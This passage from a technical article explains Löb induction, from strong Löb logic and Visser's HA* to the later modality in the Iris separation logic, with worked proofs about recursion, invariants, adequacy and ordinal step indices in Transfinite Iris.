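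Visser and Litak call the version of Löb's axiom outside the box the strong Löb axiom, and show that it is equivalent to the ordinary axiom together with this completeness principle. Both directions of the proof are short, and they work for any box that satisfies necessitation and distribution.

To get the strong axiom, suppose □A → A.

1. The completeness principle puts the supposition in a box: □(□A → A).
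2. The ordinary Löb axiom gives □A.
3. The supposition turns □A into A.

To get the completeness principle from the strong axiom, suppose A, and let B be the statement "A and □A". The argument is adapted from one by Dick de Jongh.

1. □B implies □A, because B implies A.
2. Since A holds by supposition, □B implies both A and □A, which together are B.
3. The strong axiom turns □B → B into B, and B includes □A.

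The strong axiom also implies the ordinary one, by necessitation and distribution. So Löb induction includes the axiom of provability logic, with ▷ in place of □, and adds one principle that is false for provability.

The addition matters when a proof already uses other assumptions. Birkedal states the rule for Iris with such assumptions collected in S: if S and ▷P together entail P, then S entails P. Löb's theorem does not justify the same rule for □. Let S be ¬□⊥ and P be ⊥. S and □⊥ contradict each other, so they entail ⊥. By the rule, S alone would then entail ⊥, and Peano arithmetic would refute its own consistency. The argument requires S inside the box as well, and the completeness principle makes every S available there.

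A system can use the symbol ▷ without satisfying the strong axiom, A → ▷A. Andrew Appel, Paul-André Melliès and colleagues introduced the symbol and the name "later" in 2007, in a type system for low-level languages. The worlds in their model are possible contents of memory, and a fact about memory can stop being true when the program frees or changes part of it, so A → ▷A fails. The blog post *Discussing “A very modal model of a modern, major, general type system”* notes that their system therefore has only the rule that takes a proof of ▷A → A to a proof of A. The post conjectures, without proof, that the system is plain GL. If so, their ▷ obeys the same laws as the provability box.

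### Why the logic has to be intuitionistic

Classical logic cannot accommodate the completeness principle together with Löb's axiom, except in a useless way. Consider the statement ¬□⊥.

1. The completeness principle gives ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥.
2. Since ¬□⊥ abbreviates □⊥ → ⊥, Löb's axiom for ⊥ is □¬□⊥ → □⊥.
3. Combining the two gives ¬□⊥ → □⊥.
4. So ¬□⊥ leads to a contradiction, which proves ¬¬□⊥.
5. Classical logic removes the double negation and leaves □⊥.

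Because ⊥ implies everything, □⊥ implies □A for every A, so the box carries no information. The argument also shows why the completeness principle has to fail for Peano arithmetic, which is classical, because with that principle the system would prove its own inconsistency. In intuitionistic logic, the argument stops at step 4. In the step-indexed model, ▷⊥ has value 1 and ¬▷⊥ has value 0, so ¬¬▷⊥ has value ∞, but ▷⊥ has only value 1.

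On the classical reading, which evaluates implication separately at each index as in a truth table, (▷P → P) → P fails for P = 3. The table shows why. ▷P → P would be false at index 3 but true again from index 4 on, because ▷P is false there. At index 4, (▷P → P) → P would therefore have a true premise and a false conclusion. With intuitionistic implication, ▷P → P stays false after index 3, because an implication must also hold at all smaller indices. The ordinary Löb axiom holds even with truth-table implication, provided that ▷P requires P to hold at all smaller indices, because its premise ▷(▷P → P) is then false at index 4 as a result of the failure at index 3.

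The strong axiom also simplifies the self-referential sentences of the incompleteness theorems. In GL, the sentence H from Löb's proof is equivalent to □A → A. The strong axiom makes □A → A equivalent to A, so H is equivalent to A. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is equivalent to ¬□⊥ in GL. The strong axiom refutes ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence becomes equivalent to ⊥. Visser and Litak remark that the strong axiom makes de Jongh and Sambin's theorem about solutions of such self-referential equations almost trivial.

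### Consistency and finished theorems

If we read ▷ as "provable", ¬▷⊥ would mean that the system is consistent, yet it is false at every index. The logic still cannot prove ⊥. The formula ▷⊥ means only that ⊥ holds one step from now, which is true at index 0 because there is no such step. Peano arithmetic cannot prove the corresponding sentence, ¬□⊥, even though that sentence is true.

Applying ▷ to ⊥ repeatedly gives ▷⊥, ▷▷⊥, ▷▷▷⊥ and so on, with values 1, 2, 3 and so on. Visser and Litak call these formulas degrees of falsity. They prove that in strong Löb logic, every formula without propositional variables is equivalent to a degree of falsity or to "true", and the degrees combine by the same rules as Bergwerf's numbers. The P with value 3 in the worked example could therefore have been the formula ▷▷▷⊥. In arithmetic, □⊥ means that the system is inconsistent, □□⊥ means that it proves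 its own inconsistency, and so on. All of these sentences are false for Peano arithmetic, but it cannot refute any of them.

Although ▷P → P is not a law, anyone who has proved ▷P without assumptions may conclude P. The proof shows that ▷P has value ∞. Since ▷P has value k + 1 when P has value k, P must have value ∞ too. If P has value 3, then ▷P has value 4, so ▷P is not a theorem and the rule does not apply. The rule gives P only when ▷P holds at all indices, whereas the implication ▷P → P would have to give P at any single index where ▷P holds. *Garlene* uses this rule to turn theorems of guarded recursion into ordinary theorems of Lean. A proof about a running program may accumulate one ▷ per step, and the user removes them all at the end.

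Provability has a similar rule. If Peano arithmetic proves □A, then it proves A. The sentence □A has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", and Peano arithmetic proves only true sentences of that form, a property called Σ₁-soundness. So if it proves □A, some number does code a proof of A. Consistency alone would not be enough. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a system that is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. This system proves □⊥, whether □ means provability in Peano arithmetic or in the system itself, but it does not prove ⊥.

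In 1971, the logician Rohit Parikh studied what happens when one adds this rule to a system. Visser and Zoethout explain in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) that the rule gives a Σ₁-sound system no new theorems but makes some proofs much shorter. They also show that, for a consistent system, basic arithmetic cannot prove even that a contradiction derivable with the rule is also derivable without it.

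### A provability box that satisfies the completeness principle

The completeness principle fails for Peano arithmetic, but some systems prove it for their own provability. By the argument above, a classical system can do this only if it also proves its own inconsistency. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which proves □A for every A, so A → □A holds trivially. A system that proves the principle without proving every □A has to be intuitionistic. The natural starting point is Heyting arithmetic (HA), which is Peano arithmetic without the law of excluded middle. In 1982 Albert Visser constructed an extension of it, HA*, that proves A → □A for every sentence A, where □ means provability in HA* itself.

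The construction translates each sentence into a stronger one. It replaces A → B with "A → B, and HA proves A → B", where A and B have already been translated, and it treats "for all x" in the same way. Equations, "and", "or" and "there exists" stay as they are. Every translated sentence implies its own provability in HA, which can be shown by induction on the length of the sentence. For implications and "for all", this works because the translation explicitly adds the provability claim. HA* consists of all sentences whose translations HA proves.

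HA* is consistent if HA is, since the two systems prove the same sentences of the form "some number passes this mechanical check", and ⊥ is one of these. But HA* proves ¬¬□⊥, by the first four steps of the argument about classical logic, so it proves that it cannot be consistent, though it is. A consistent system can contain such a theorem as long as it never derives □⊥ from ¬¬□⊥. Visser and Litak concede that HA* is perhaps not philosophically convincing, but they value it as a tool. Visser used it, for example, to simplify Michael Beeson's proof that HA does not settle certain principles about the continuity of computable operations.

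The logic of the strong axiom is intuitionistic strong Löb logic, or iSL. Its Kripke models have two kinds of arrows, one for the modality and one for intuitionistic implication. According to *Proof Theory for Intuitionistic Strong Löb Logic* (2020), the models validate A → □A because every modal arrow must also be an implication arrow. HA* satisfies all the laws of iSL, but Mojtaba Mojtahedi pointed out that it also satisfies others. Visser and Zoethout found an arithmetical system whose provability satisfies exactly the laws of iSL.

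Their system extends HA with a completeness principle for a weaker notion, slow provability. A slow proof may use an axiom only if a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at the axiom's code number. The function has a value at every number, so every axiom is allowed, but HA cannot prove this. In the extended system, every true statement is slowly provable and every slowly provable statement is provable, which again gives A → □A.

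Löb induction is therefore correct for some precise readings of "provable", but even under these readings □ and ▷ are not interchangeable. The step-indexed model validates ▷⊥ → (A or ¬A), because ▷⊥ holds only at index 0, and there is no smaller index at which A could change from false to true. The corresponding law fails for HA*, since adding □⊥, the assumption that HA* is inconsistent, does not make its logic classical, as Visser and Litak note.

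## What does Löb induction do in an Iris proof?

Engineers who prove programs correct meet Löb induction mainly in Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share and change memory. Iris is a separation logic, so its propositions describe ownership as well as facts. The proposition ℓ ↦ 5 means that memory cell ℓ contains 5 and that the part of the program under discussion owns the cell, so no other part can change it. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for separate pieces of memory. The basic idea, according to logsem's *The Iris Tutorial in Lean*, is that a program must own a resource before interacting with it. Users can supply Iris with the definition of whichever programming language they want to reason about.

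Specifications in Iris are Hoare triples. The triple {P} e {Q} means that if P holds when the program e starts, then e never crashes, and Q holds of its result if it finishes. This is partial correctness, since the triple does not guarantee that e finishes.

### From proof-carrying code to Iris

Step indices came to this field from research on untrusted machine code. In proof-carrying code, a supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Andrew Appel and David McAllester wanted such proofs to depend only on logic and the definition of the machine, so they had to define what it means for a value in memory to have a given type. For recursive types, the obvious definition is circular. In 2001 they instead defined what it means for a value to have type A for k steps. Roughly, it means that no program can go wrong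 within k steps by treating the value as an A. Whether a value has a recursive type for k steps then depends only on what holds for fewer steps.

The drawback was that every proof had to include arithmetic on k. In 2007 Appel, Melliès, Richards and Vouillon hid the index behind the modality ▷. The blog post *Discussing “A very modal model of a modern, major, general type system”* describes a second circularity they faced, which comes from references, the values that point to mutable memory. The meaning of a type depends on what memory contains, and a description of memory has to include the types of the values in it. ▷ removes this circularity too, because the types in the description only have to hold one step later.

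Iris began in 2013 out of a failed book project by Derek Dreyer and Lars Birkedal, according to the abstract of the ECOOP keynote *Iris* (2017). Its ▷ lowers the step index and leaves the memory unchanged, so it satisfies A → ▷A, unlike the ▷ from 2007. Iris therefore has the full rule of Löb induction. Changes to memory are handled by the rules for programs instead.

### The rules

Iris defines triples through weakest preconditions. The proposition wp e {Q} means that e is safe to run with the resources at hand and that Q will hold of its result if it finishes. The triple {P} e {Q} then means that P entails wp e {Q}. The Iris Project's *The Iris 4.2 Reference* (2024) gives a long definition of wp, which also keeps track of memory, other threads and shared state. Without that bookkeeping it has two cases:

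- If e is already a value v, then wp e {Q} is Q(v).
- Otherwise, wp e {Q} means that e can take a step, and that ▷ wp e′ {Q} holds for every e′ that it can step to.

The definition refers to itself under a ▷, so it is an instance of guarded recursion. It also links the step index to the program, since each step of execution accounts for one ▷. Most Iris proofs about recursive functions depend on three rules:

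- **Löb induction:** if S and ▷P together entail P, then S entails P.
- **Monotonicity:** if P entails Q, then ▷P entails ▷Q.
- **Program step:** if e always steps to e′ without touching memory, as in a function call, then ▷ wp e′ {Q} entails wp e {Q}.

Suppose we want to prove wp e {Q}, and some of our hypotheses start with ▷. When e steps to e′, the program-step rule changes the goal to ▷ wp e′ {Q}. By monotonicity, we can then remove one ▷ from the goal and from each hypothesis that has one. Hypotheses without a ▷ stay unchanged, because P entails ▷P. One step of execution thus turns a hypothesis ▷P into P. Birkedal combines these moves into a single rule for function calls: a proof of {P} body {Q} gives {▷P} call {Q}.

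The Iris Project notes that Löb induction does not need its own axiom, because it follows from guarded recursion and the principle that P entails ▷P. The proof is the earlier construction of lob from the type S = ▷S → A, with propositions in place of types.

### A function that only calls itself

Let loop be the function defined by loop(x) = loop(x). A call to it steps to the same call forever. For any postcondition Q and any argument v, Iris proves wp loop(v) {Q}. Call this proposition P.

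| Line | Hypothesis | Goal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | P | what we want to prove |
| 2 | ▷P | P | Löb induction |
| 3 | ▷P | ▷P | program step, since loop(v) steps to loop(v) |
| 4 | P | P | monotonicity |

At line 2 the hypothesis is too weak to prove the goal. The call takes a step, so line 3 puts a ▷ on the goal as well. The hypothesis and goal now match, so the proof could stop there. Iris's tactics, the commands that build a proof interactively, go on to line 4 because a larger program usually has more code to verify after the call.

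Since Q was arbitrary, it can be False. The triple {True} loop(v) {False} is correct, because it means only that loop(v) never returns a result.

The same argument fails for a program that returns. If the program is 5, which is already a value, and Q is False, Löb induction still gives the hypothesis ▷P. But wp 5 {False} is by definition False, and the program takes no step that would remove the ▷. For a function that returns in some cases and calls itself in others, the proof has to establish Q directly wherever the function returns, and can use the induction hypothesis only where the function calls itself.

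Textbooks usually have a special rule for verifying the body of a recursive function while assuming that its recursive calls meet the specification. Iris's source code includes this rule as a lemma whose statement contains no ▷. The proof starts with Löb induction, takes one program step and then removes the ▷, as in the table. According to the comment above the lemma, the developers do not use it because Löb induction is easier to apply directly.

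Löb induction can also verify programs that contain no recursive definitions, where the textbook rule for them does not apply. Birkedal uses it to verify Turing's fixed-point combinator, a relative of the Y combinator. Unfolding the combinator takes a step of execution, and this step removes the ▷ from the hypothesis.

### Quicksort

A more realistic example comes from de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues (2026), in *Iris in Lean*, who rebuilt Iris in the proof assistant Lean. They verify quicksort, written in HeapLang, a small concurrent language that comes with Iris. With some notation simplified, the program is:

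```
quicksort(l) =
  if l is empty, return l
  otherwise:
    read the first element h and the rest t
    (t1, t2) = partition(h, t)
    a = quicksort(t1)
    b = quicksort(t2)
    return append(a, cons(h, b))
```

The specification's precondition is the predicate isList l xs, which means that the value l represents the mathematical list xs in memory and that the program owns the memory cells involved. The postcondition is that the result represents some sorted permutation ys of xs.

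1. The tactic iloeb starts Löb induction. It adds the hypothesis that one step later, quicksort meets its specification for every l and xs. The hypothesis has to cover every list because the recursive calls sort other lists than the original one.
2. The tactic wp_rec executes the call to quicksort. This is a program step, so the hypothesis loses its ▷.
3. If xs is empty, the program returns l, and the empty list is a sorted permutation of itself.
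4. Otherwise, the definition of isList provides ownership of a cell that contains h and a pointer to the rest, and ownership of the rest itself. The program reads the cell.
5. The specification of partition exchanges ownership of the rest for ownership of two separate lists. One contains the elements greater than h, and the other contains the remaining elements.
6. The induction hypothesis, applied to the first recursive call, gives a sorted permutation of the first list.
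7. The same hypothesis, applied to the second call, gives a sorted permutation of the second list.
8. The specifications of cons and append give ownership of the combined list.
9. Two facts about mathematical lists remain, namely that the combined list is sorted and that it is a permutation of xs. Lean's general-purpose tactic grind proves both after the user points it to two library lemmas.

A single program step, at line 2, makes the hypothesis available for both recursive calls. The proof can use the hypothesis any number of times because it is persistent, meaning it asserts no exclusive ownership. (Iris writes persistence with the symbol □, which does not mean provability there.) Ownership of the second list can be used only once, and the proof must keep it from line 5 to line 7. This is possible because the first recursive call receives ownership only of the first list and so cannot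 access the second.

The proof doesn't depend on the two lists being shorter than the original. A proof by ordinary induction on the length of the list would depend on this, and would also establish termination. Löb induction requires only that each recursive call come after a step. If we replaced the body of quicksort with a call to quicksort on the same list, the function would never return, but the argument used for `loop` would prove the same specification.

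Löb induction requires some care because the induction hypothesis is a copy of the goal as it stands when the `iLöb` tactic runs. Jung's note *mention how to use iLöb for recursive functions*, an addition to the HeapLang documentation, advises users to simplify the program before running the tactic. Otherwise, the hypothesis will probably not match the recursive call when the proof reaches it. De Medeiros and colleagues also present a tactic called Wander, which can carry out all the separation-logic reasoning in the quicksort proof automatically, leaving only the facts about mathematical lists to the `grind` tactic.

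### Shared memory and invariants

Quicksort runs in one thread, which owns the list, but threads that share a memory cell cannot each own it. An Iris proof can instead put the cell under an invariant, a proposition that holds between all steps of execution and that the proof of every thread may use.

One of the example programs in *Iris in Lean* is a counter that several threads can increase. The function incr reads the current number n and then executes a compare-and-exchange, a single machine step that writes n + 1 if the cell still contains n and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If another thread has changed the cell in the meantime, incr calls itself. Ordinary induction has no quantity to use here, because nothing gets smaller from one attempt to the next and other threads might make every attempt fail. Löb induction instead lets the proof assume, under a ▷, that incr meets its specification.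 By the time incr calls itself, it has taken several steps, which remove the ▷, so the proof can use the assumption for the recursive call.

The rules for the shared cell also involve ▷. According to the Iris Project's manual, anyone who has ▷P can turn it into an invariant with content P. A thread may later open the invariant for one atomic step, which no other thread can interrupt. The thread receives ▷P when it opens the invariant and must return ▷P when the step ends. It may not open the same invariant again during that step.

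The thread receives ▷P, and not P, because an invariant may contain any proposition at all, including propositions about invariants. Invariants of this kind are called higher-order or impredicative. Foo, Nguyen and Chin (2026), in *Iris on Indirection Theory*, show the difficulty with a language that has locks, each of which protects some memory that a proposition describes. The obvious definitions are:

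Heap = Location → Resource

Resource = Value or Lock(Proposition)

Proposition = Heap → {true, false}

A heap thus contains resources, a resource may contain a proposition, and a proposition is a function from heaps to truth values. No sets satisfy these equations, for the same reason that none satisfies S = S → Bool. Iris uses the same remedy, making what a heap contains at one step index depend only on what propositions mean at smaller indices. A proof that retrieves a stored proposition P therefore gets ▷P. Iris would be inconsistent if invariants yielded P immediately instead of ▷P.

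In practice the ▷ is often easy to remove. Iris calls propositions about plain data, such as ℓ ↦ 5, timeless, and a proof can drop the ▷ from them almost immediately. The content of the counter's invariant is timeless. According to teaching material from the University of Illinois Chicago, the ▷ on an invariant's content is usually not an issue. If P is not timeless, for instance because it mentions another invariant, a program step removes the ▷ by the same rule as in the proof about loop. Later credits, a newer device, let a proof save the right to remove a ▷ and use it elsewhere.

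Iris needs ▷ both to keep recursive reasoning by Löb induction from being circular and to give meaning to the propositions stored in higher-order invariants. *The Essence of Higher-Order Concurrent Separation Logic* (2017) derives Iris's whole apparatus for specifying programs from a base logic that contains only the usual connectives of separation logic and a handful of modalities, including ▷.

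### What the adequacy theorem delivers

A proof of wp e {Q} is a proof inside Iris, about propositions with step indices and ownership. An adequacy theorem turns this proof into a fact about how the program runs, stated without ▷ or any other notion from Iris, for example that the program cannot crash.

For example, suppose Iris proves that a program e returns only the value true, and e runs for n steps and returns v. Each step unfolds the definition of wp once and adds one ▷, so Iris proves ▷▷…▷(v = true) with n copies of ▷. This proof uses no assumptions, so the stripping rule for finished theorems removes every ▷ and leaves v = true. That statement does not depend on the step index, so it is a plain fact about v. A similar argument shows that e cannot get stuck along the way, because the definition of wp also requires e to be able to take a step at every stage.

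The Iris Project derives three consequences from its general theorem. In every state the program can reach, each thread has either finished or can take another step. If the main thread returns a value, that value satisfies the postcondition. And if the proof shows that memory always stays within some set of allowed states, memory stays within that set in every actual run.

De Medeiros and colleagues apply the theorem to a program called sortAndCheck, which builds a list of integers in memory, sorts it with quicksort and checks whether the result is in order. They first prove in Iris that the program returns true. The adequacy theorem for HeapLang then gives an ordinary Lean theorem that, for every list of integers, sortAndCheck never gets stuck and returns true if it terminates. A reader who trusts Lean and accepts the definition of how HeapLang programs run does not have to trust Iris or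 know what ▷ means.

The adequacy theorem is a theorem about Iris, proved in Rocq or Lean. The Iris Project also proves in Rocq that Iris is consistent, in the strong sense that it cannot prove False under any number of ▷s. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not prevent such a proof, because it rules out only that a system proves its own consistency. According to the Iris Project's current manual, *The Iris 4.5 Reference* (2026), Rocq has checked every result in it, apart from a footnoted exception about the uniqueness of the solution to a certain equation.

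The theorem covers the program as Iris models it. According to UIC's *Iris Projects*, a set of course slides, the first step in verifying a real program is to translate it into a model in the proof assistant. The proof would not catch an error in that translation or in the definition of the language. Adequacy also guarantees only that a statement of this kind is true if Iris proves it. A talk at the Iris Workshop (2026) discussed the converse, completeness, which is whether Iris has enough rules to prove every true statement of this kind.

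### Iris in use

Dozens of people have contributed to Iris over more than a decade. De Medeiros and colleagues cite, as examples of its use, 13 papers that build program logics on it and 7 that use it to model type systems. The UIC slides list projects for several languages in everyday use: RustBelt for Rust, Perennial for Go, RefinedC for C, and Iris-Wasm for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run. The June 2026 workshop was the sixth. The Lean version of the Iris tutorial has a chapter on the later modality, and logsem intends it for readers from advanced undergraduates upwards.

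RustBelt, published by Ralf Jung and colleagues in 2018, is probably the best-known application. The compiler for the Rust programming language rejects programs that might misuse memory. Its rules also exclude some useful code, so programmers can mark sections as unsafe and take responsibility for them. Many of Rust's standard libraries contain such sections. RustBelt defines the meaning of each type as an Iris predicate on values and proves that a simplified version of Rust's typing rules respects these meanings. For a library with unsafe code, one then proves by hand that the library behaves as its type requires. Rust types can be recursive and can describe shared memory, so the definitions rely on ▷ for the same reasons that Appel and his colleagues needed step indices.

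*TypeDis* (Moine, Balzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for a newer purpose. Its type system for parallel programs guarantees that tasks running at the same time never obtain pointers to each other's newly allocated data, so each task can clean up its own memory without waiting for the others. A proof checked in Rocq shows that a well-typed program keeps this property throughout its execution and gets stuck only if it tries to access an array out of bounds. The proof gives each type a meaning in Iris and finishes with an adequacy theorem.

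The Lean version of Iris makes these methods available in a second major proof assistant. The port of the core library is complete except for generalized step indices, which allow indices other than the natural numbers. More than 80% of the separation logic for HeapLang has also been ported. One motive was access to Mathlib, Lean's library of nearly 2.5 million lines of formal mathematics, and another was speed. On a test program with 100 function calls, checking the proof took 1.06 seconds in Lean and 11.2 seconds in Rocq, though de Medeiros and colleagues caution that their benchmarks are synthetic. Researchers can also use the new version to port other logics built on Iris. A team of language-model agents produced a first port of Total Eris, a logic for probabilistic programs, within a few days.

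In an October 2026 paper, Foo and colleagues show that Iris's base logic can be built on much simpler mathematics. Iris normally solves the circular equations for stored propositions with a general theory of types whose elements can be equal up to n steps. Foo and colleagues start from indirection theory, an older and simpler method used in Appel's Verified Software Toolchain, which verifies C programs. They give every proposition a level. Level 0 has only one, trivial proposition. A proposition of level n + 1 is a predicate on resources that store propositions of level n, combined with a less detailed version of itself for level n. This is ordinary recursion on n, so no circular equation is left to solve. ▷P holds at a level if P holds at every lower level, so Löb induction becomes strong induction on levels, where one proves a statement for level n by assuming it for all lower levels.

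The whole development takes under 1,700 lines of Lean, compared with about 60,000 for the port by de Medeiros and colleagues, though the port also includes Iris's interactive tactics and much of HeapLang. The drawback of the simpler construction is that resources now depend on the level, so proving ownership of a resource requires a matching version of it for each level. Foo and colleagues nevertheless rebuilt invariants and weakest preconditions on this foundation and used them to verify several small programs, including concurrent ones.

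## What does the later modality cost, and what happens without it?

Spies, Gäher and colleagues (2022) note in *Later Credits* that Iris users often regard ▷ as a "necessary evil". It gets in the way when a proof needs a hypothesis immediately, and a logic with finite step indices cannot show in general that programs terminate. But Iris would be inconsistent without ▷.

### The paradox behind the guard

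*The Essence of Higher-Order Concurrent Separation Logic* establishes the inconsistency, and the Iris Project's manual gives the argument in full. It starts with saved propositions, a device that gives a proposition a name. Three rules govern them:

- A proof can create a new name γ for any proposition, including one that mentions γ.
- Names are permanent.
- If γ names both P and Q, then P and Q are equivalent.

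In Iris, the third rule gives only ▷(P ↔ Q). Suppose that it gave P ↔ Q immediately, and define

A(γ) = "γ names some proposition P, and ¬P holds".

The first rule lets us create a γ that names A(γ) itself. The result is a version of the liar paradox:

1. Suppose A(γ). Then γ names some P for which ¬P holds.
2. γ also names A(γ), so P and A(γ) are equivalent.
3. Hence ¬A(γ), which contradicts the supposition. This proves ¬A(γ).
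4. Now γ names A(γ), and ¬A(γ) holds. By definition, that makes A(γ) true, which contradicts line 3.

With the ▷ in place, line 2 gives the equivalence only one step later. ¬P and A(γ) still hold at that step, so supposing A(γ) leads to ▷⊥ instead of ⊥. Line 3 therefore doesn't refute A(γ), and line 4 doesn't follow.

With the guard, the liar proposition A(γ) is equivalent to ▷¬A(γ), and we can work out its numerical truth value. If A(γ) had value 0, then ¬A(γ) and ▷¬A(γ) would both have value ∞, contradicting the equivalence. So A(γ) has a nonzero value, which gives ¬A(γ) value 0 and ▷¬A(γ) value 1. A(γ) therefore has value 1 too, which makes it equivalent to ▷⊥, a harmless proposition that holds only at index 0.

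Invariants that open without a ▷ lead to the same contradiction, because they can be used to encode names. The construction uses two tokens for each γ, "start" and "done". A proof can exchange start for done and can copy done, but start and done cannot exist together. "γ names P" now means that some invariant has the content "either start, or done together with P".

Suppose γ names both P and Q in this sense, and P holds. We open the first invariant. If it contains start, we exchange start for done and put done and P back. Either way, we keep a copy of done. We then open the second invariant, which must contain Q because it cannot contain start once done exists. So P leads to Q, and by the same argument Q leads to P. This is close enough to the third rule for the liar argument to go through. In real Iris, opening the second invariant yields ▷Q instead of Q, and the argument stops there.

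The proof assumes little about Iris beyond its rules for invariants and tokens. A designer who wants invariants without ▷ therefore has to give up something else, such as the freedom to put any proposition into an invariant.

### What finite step indices cannot establish

A safety property, such as "this program never crashes", means that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. A liveness property, such as "this program terminates", means that something good eventually happens, so a finite run can't show a violation. A program that has run for a million steps might still stop. *Transfinite Iris* (Spies, Gäher et al., 2021) observes that step-indexing suits safety because it gives meaning to a program through finite portions of its runs. "This program terminates within 1,000 steps" is also a safety property, and earlier extensions of Iris could prove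 such statements when the user supplied the bound.

The limitation matters even for a programmer who only wants to make a function faster. Memoization stores the results of a recursive function in a table, so that the program computes each result only once. Spies and colleagues consider a general-purpose memoizer written in OCaml. Ordinary step-indexed logics can prove that if the memoized function returns a result, the original function returns the same one. Suppose that when the table has no entry for x, the memoized function calls itself on x again instead of running the original function's code. It then runs forever on every input, yet the theorem still holds, just as Iris can prove any postcondition for a function that only calls itself.

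Comparing two programs step by step, up to a finite step index, cannot show that one can run forever whenever the other does. Suppose program t loops forever, and program s picks a number n, runs for n steps and stops. For every number i, some run of s matches t for i steps, so the comparison succeeds at every finite index. But the run may depend on i, and every run of s eventually stops.

### An existence claim without a witness

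The same problem appears inside the logic, without any programs. Write ▷ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n copies of ▷ in front, and let E be the proposition

∃n. ▷ⁿ⊥,

"there is a number n such that ▷ⁿ⊥ holds". Löb induction proves E in three steps:

1. By Löb induction, we may assume ▷E, which is ▷∃n. ▷ⁿ⊥.
2. In Iris, ▷ commutes with "there is", so the assumption gives ∃n. ▷▷ⁿ⊥.
3. Take such an n. Then ▷ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds, so n + 1 is a witness for E.

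But no particular n works. If Iris proved ▷ⁿ⊥ for some n, stripping the ▷s from that theorem would give a proof of ⊥. The truth values also show this, since ▷ⁿ⊥ has value n and so fails at index n and above. E holds at index i if some ▷ⁿ⊥ holds there, and n = i + 1 always works, so E holds at every index. But each index needs a larger witness than the one before. The proof of E only takes a witness from the assumption and adds 1, much as the agent in the procrastination paradox always leaves a task to its successor.

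Spies and colleagues identify the missing principle as the existential property: if ∃x. Φ(x) is valid in the logic, then Φ(x) is valid for some particular x. Without this property, a proof of termination may not show that the program terminates. Suppose we express termination as ∃n. ▷ⁿH, where H is the statement that the program has halted. Since ⊥ implies H, E implies ∃n. ▷ⁿH, so this statement can be proved in Iris for every program, including those that loop forever.

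### Ordinals as step indices

Transfinite Iris restores the existential property by using ordinals as step indices. The ordinals begin with the natural numbers and continue with ω, the first ordinal greater than all of them, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. ▷P holds at an index if P holds at every smaller index, which for natural numbers is the same rule as before. Löb induction remains sound because it requires only that no sequence of indices decreases forever, which is true of the ordinals.

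The difference first shows at ω:

| Step index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | all larger natural numbers | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ▷⊥ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| ▷▷⊥ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| ▷▷▷⊥ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| E = ∃n. ▷ⁿ⊥ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| ▷E | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| ∃n. ▷▷ⁿ⊥ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |

No natural number n is large enough for ▷ⁿ⊥ to hold at ω, so E fails there and is no longer valid. The derivation breaks at the step that needs ▷ to commute with "there is". As the last two rows show, ▷E holds at ω but ∃n. ▷▷ⁿ⊥ does not.

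The proof of the existential property generalizes this example. Suppose no Φ(x) is valid. Then for each x we can choose an index at which Φ(x) fails. Let β be an ordinal at least as large as all the chosen indices. A statement that fails at one index also fails at every larger one, so every Φ(x) fails at β, and therefore ∃x. Φ(x) fails at β. This argument doesn't work when the indices are natural numbers, because an infinite collection of them may have no upper bound. With ordinal indices, an upper bound exists as long as x ranges over a small enough collection, such as the natural numbers.

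Spies and colleagues also prove that the loss of the commuting rule is unavoidable. Any logic with Löb induction and the commuting rule can derive E as above. If it also had the existential property, it would prove ▷ⁿ⊥ for some n, and stripping the ▷s would give ⊥. A consistent logic that allows stripping must therefore lack Löb induction, the commuting rule, or the existential property.

Transfinite Iris also loses the rule that turns ▷(P ∗ Q) into ▷P ∗ ▷Q. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q means that there is a way to divide the resources into a part for P and a part for Q, but at ω, each smaller index might need a different division. Some existing Iris proofs use these two rules. Spies and colleagues adapted several of these proofs with minor changes, but their method did not cover every case, and they name RustBelt's type system as one exception.

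### Termination proofs with a budget

To prove in Transfinite Iris that a program terminates, one starts with an ordinal. A program step alone no longer suffices to remove a ▷ from a hypothesis. The proof must also replace the ordinal with a smaller one, which it can do only finitely many times in any run because ordinals cannot decrease forever. The theorem that derives the program's actual termination from such a proof uses the existential property to extract the ordinal from the logic.

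This change blocks the proof for a function that only calls itself. Suppose we try to prove by Löb induction that the function terminates with every budget. If the budget is above 0, we can lower it, remove the ▷ from the induction hypothesis, and use the hypothesis for the smaller budget. If the budget is 0, we can't lower it, so the ▷ stays and the proof fails.

Budgets above the natural numbers are useful when the length of a run depends on something the program has yet to compute. Suppose a program calls u, which returns a number k, and then calls f k times. If u needs a budget of a and each call to f needs b, no natural number is a large enough budget for every possible k. The ordinal ω + a is enough. The proof spends a on the call to u, and once k is known, it lowers ω to k·b + 1 for the rest of the run. (The sum here is a version of ordinal addition in which the order does not matter,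 so that different parts of a proof can divide a budget freely.)

Löb induction can still be useful in a termination proof. One example from Spies and colleagues is an event loop, which repeatedly takes a task from a stack and runs it. Tasks may add further tasks, so the stack can grow before it shrinks, and ordinary induction on its size fails. The proof instead requires a fixed amount of credit for adding a task and stores that credit with the stack. When the loop runs the task, the proof uses the stored credit to remove the ▷ from the Löb induction hypothesis. Partial and total correctness proofs thus use the same Löb induction rule but differ in what they require to remove the ▷.

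Spies and colleagues used the same method for a small language with asynchronous channels, which models the core of JavaScript's promises. An earlier proof that all programs in this language terminate needed a 40-page appendix to define and use its main construction. The new proof takes 500 lines of Coq, and another 350 lines extend it to a richer type system. These termination results cover only sequential programs, and Spies and colleagues leave concurrent ones to future work.

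### Later credits

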